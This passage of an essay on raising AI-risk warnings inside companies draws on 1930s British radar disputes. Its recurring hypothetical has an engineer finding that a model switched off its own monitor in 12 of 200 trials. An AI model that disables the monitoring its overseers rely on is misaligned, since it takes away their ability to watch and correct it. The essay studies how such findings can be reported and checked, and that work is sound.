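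The unilateralist's curse is mainly a reason for caution about acts that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous method. If Priya takes her 12 failures to the board, the board can still ask her colleagues whether she is wrong. When a report goes to someone who will check it, a mistake only wastes some time, so the five engineers should be much more willing to report than to do something irreversible.

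### What a disclosure can damage

A true warning can also do harm if it reveals sensitive details. In April 1936, while radar was secret, a colleague wrote to Tizard, alarmed that Lindemann had talked in a newspaper article of "surrounding England with rays". Similarly, if an AI researcher publishes the exact prompts that get a model to help design a pathogen, anyone can use them. Staff can guard against this by giving sensitive details only to a recipient cleared to see them, preferably one to whom the law protects disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a clear reporting process can make companies more accountable while limiting the misuse of security information and the loss of trade secrets.

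The recipient also needs a way to check what they are told, which Churchill largely lacked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let whistleblowers go to an international body. The body's council could ask for more information, propose an inspection or decide to do nothing. Inspectors would pass on only what was relevant to the treaty.

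The same restraint limits how much a warning helps rivals. A competitor learns little from hearing that a model switched off its monitor in 12 of 200 trials, but might learn a lot from how the company trained the model. Priya can report the number of trials, the conditions and the result, and leave out the training method unless the recipient needs it to check her claim. Omitting details makes her evidence harder to verify, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed, so this approach works best when an evaluator can see what she left out inside the company.

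Colleagues who expect a leak write less down, so the next engineer with a sound warning may have no memo to point to. Patrick Blackett, one of the two members who resigned from Tizard's committee, recalled that its last argument with Lindemann grew so fierce that the secretaries had to leave the room. Raising the problem with colleagues first helps, where that is safe, because they may find the mistake or join the warning.

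Watson-Watt preserved trust in another way, by disclosing that he had gone around the hierarchy. In June 1936 he had tea with Churchill and Lindemann and told them that the Air Ministry was moving too slowly on radar. He then sent a written account of the conversation to both men, and also to his own superior and the ministry's head of research. Within a week the air minister had met him, offered him the job of running the radar research station and promised his support. But Watson-Watt was hard to replace, and an engineer who fears retaliation may need to stay anonymous.

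Leaders also learn from false alarms to ignore true ones. On the earlier figures, six out of seven delays come to nothing, so a manager may conclude that the staff are alarmists even though the delays are worthwhile. Churchill was right to complain about slow progress on air defense. In 1936 Britain had never held a full-scale trial of its air defenses, and the secretary of Tizard's committee privately thought the existing system would prove useless. But Chaston thinks Churchill lost the backing of scientists who shared his worry because he supported Lindemann uncritically. Billy Mitchell similarly gave his opponents something easy to attack when he claimed that aircraft would make navies obsolete.

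AI companies already face this problem. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses the warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger as hype and says neither offered evidence. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but a survey of opinions doesn't supply the evidence Jones asks for.

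A warning can be harder to dismiss if the person raising it says in advance what result would change their mind. Lindemann was still writing about aerial mines in 1938, two years after the committee broke up over them (Churchill Archives Centre, *Official*, 1938). Priya could promise to withdraw her warning if another team, using its own monitoring software, sees the model switch that software off no more than once in 200 trials. If the true rate were 6%, a result that low would almost never happen by chance. Before the test begins, her managers should say what they will do if the other team also counts 12 failures.
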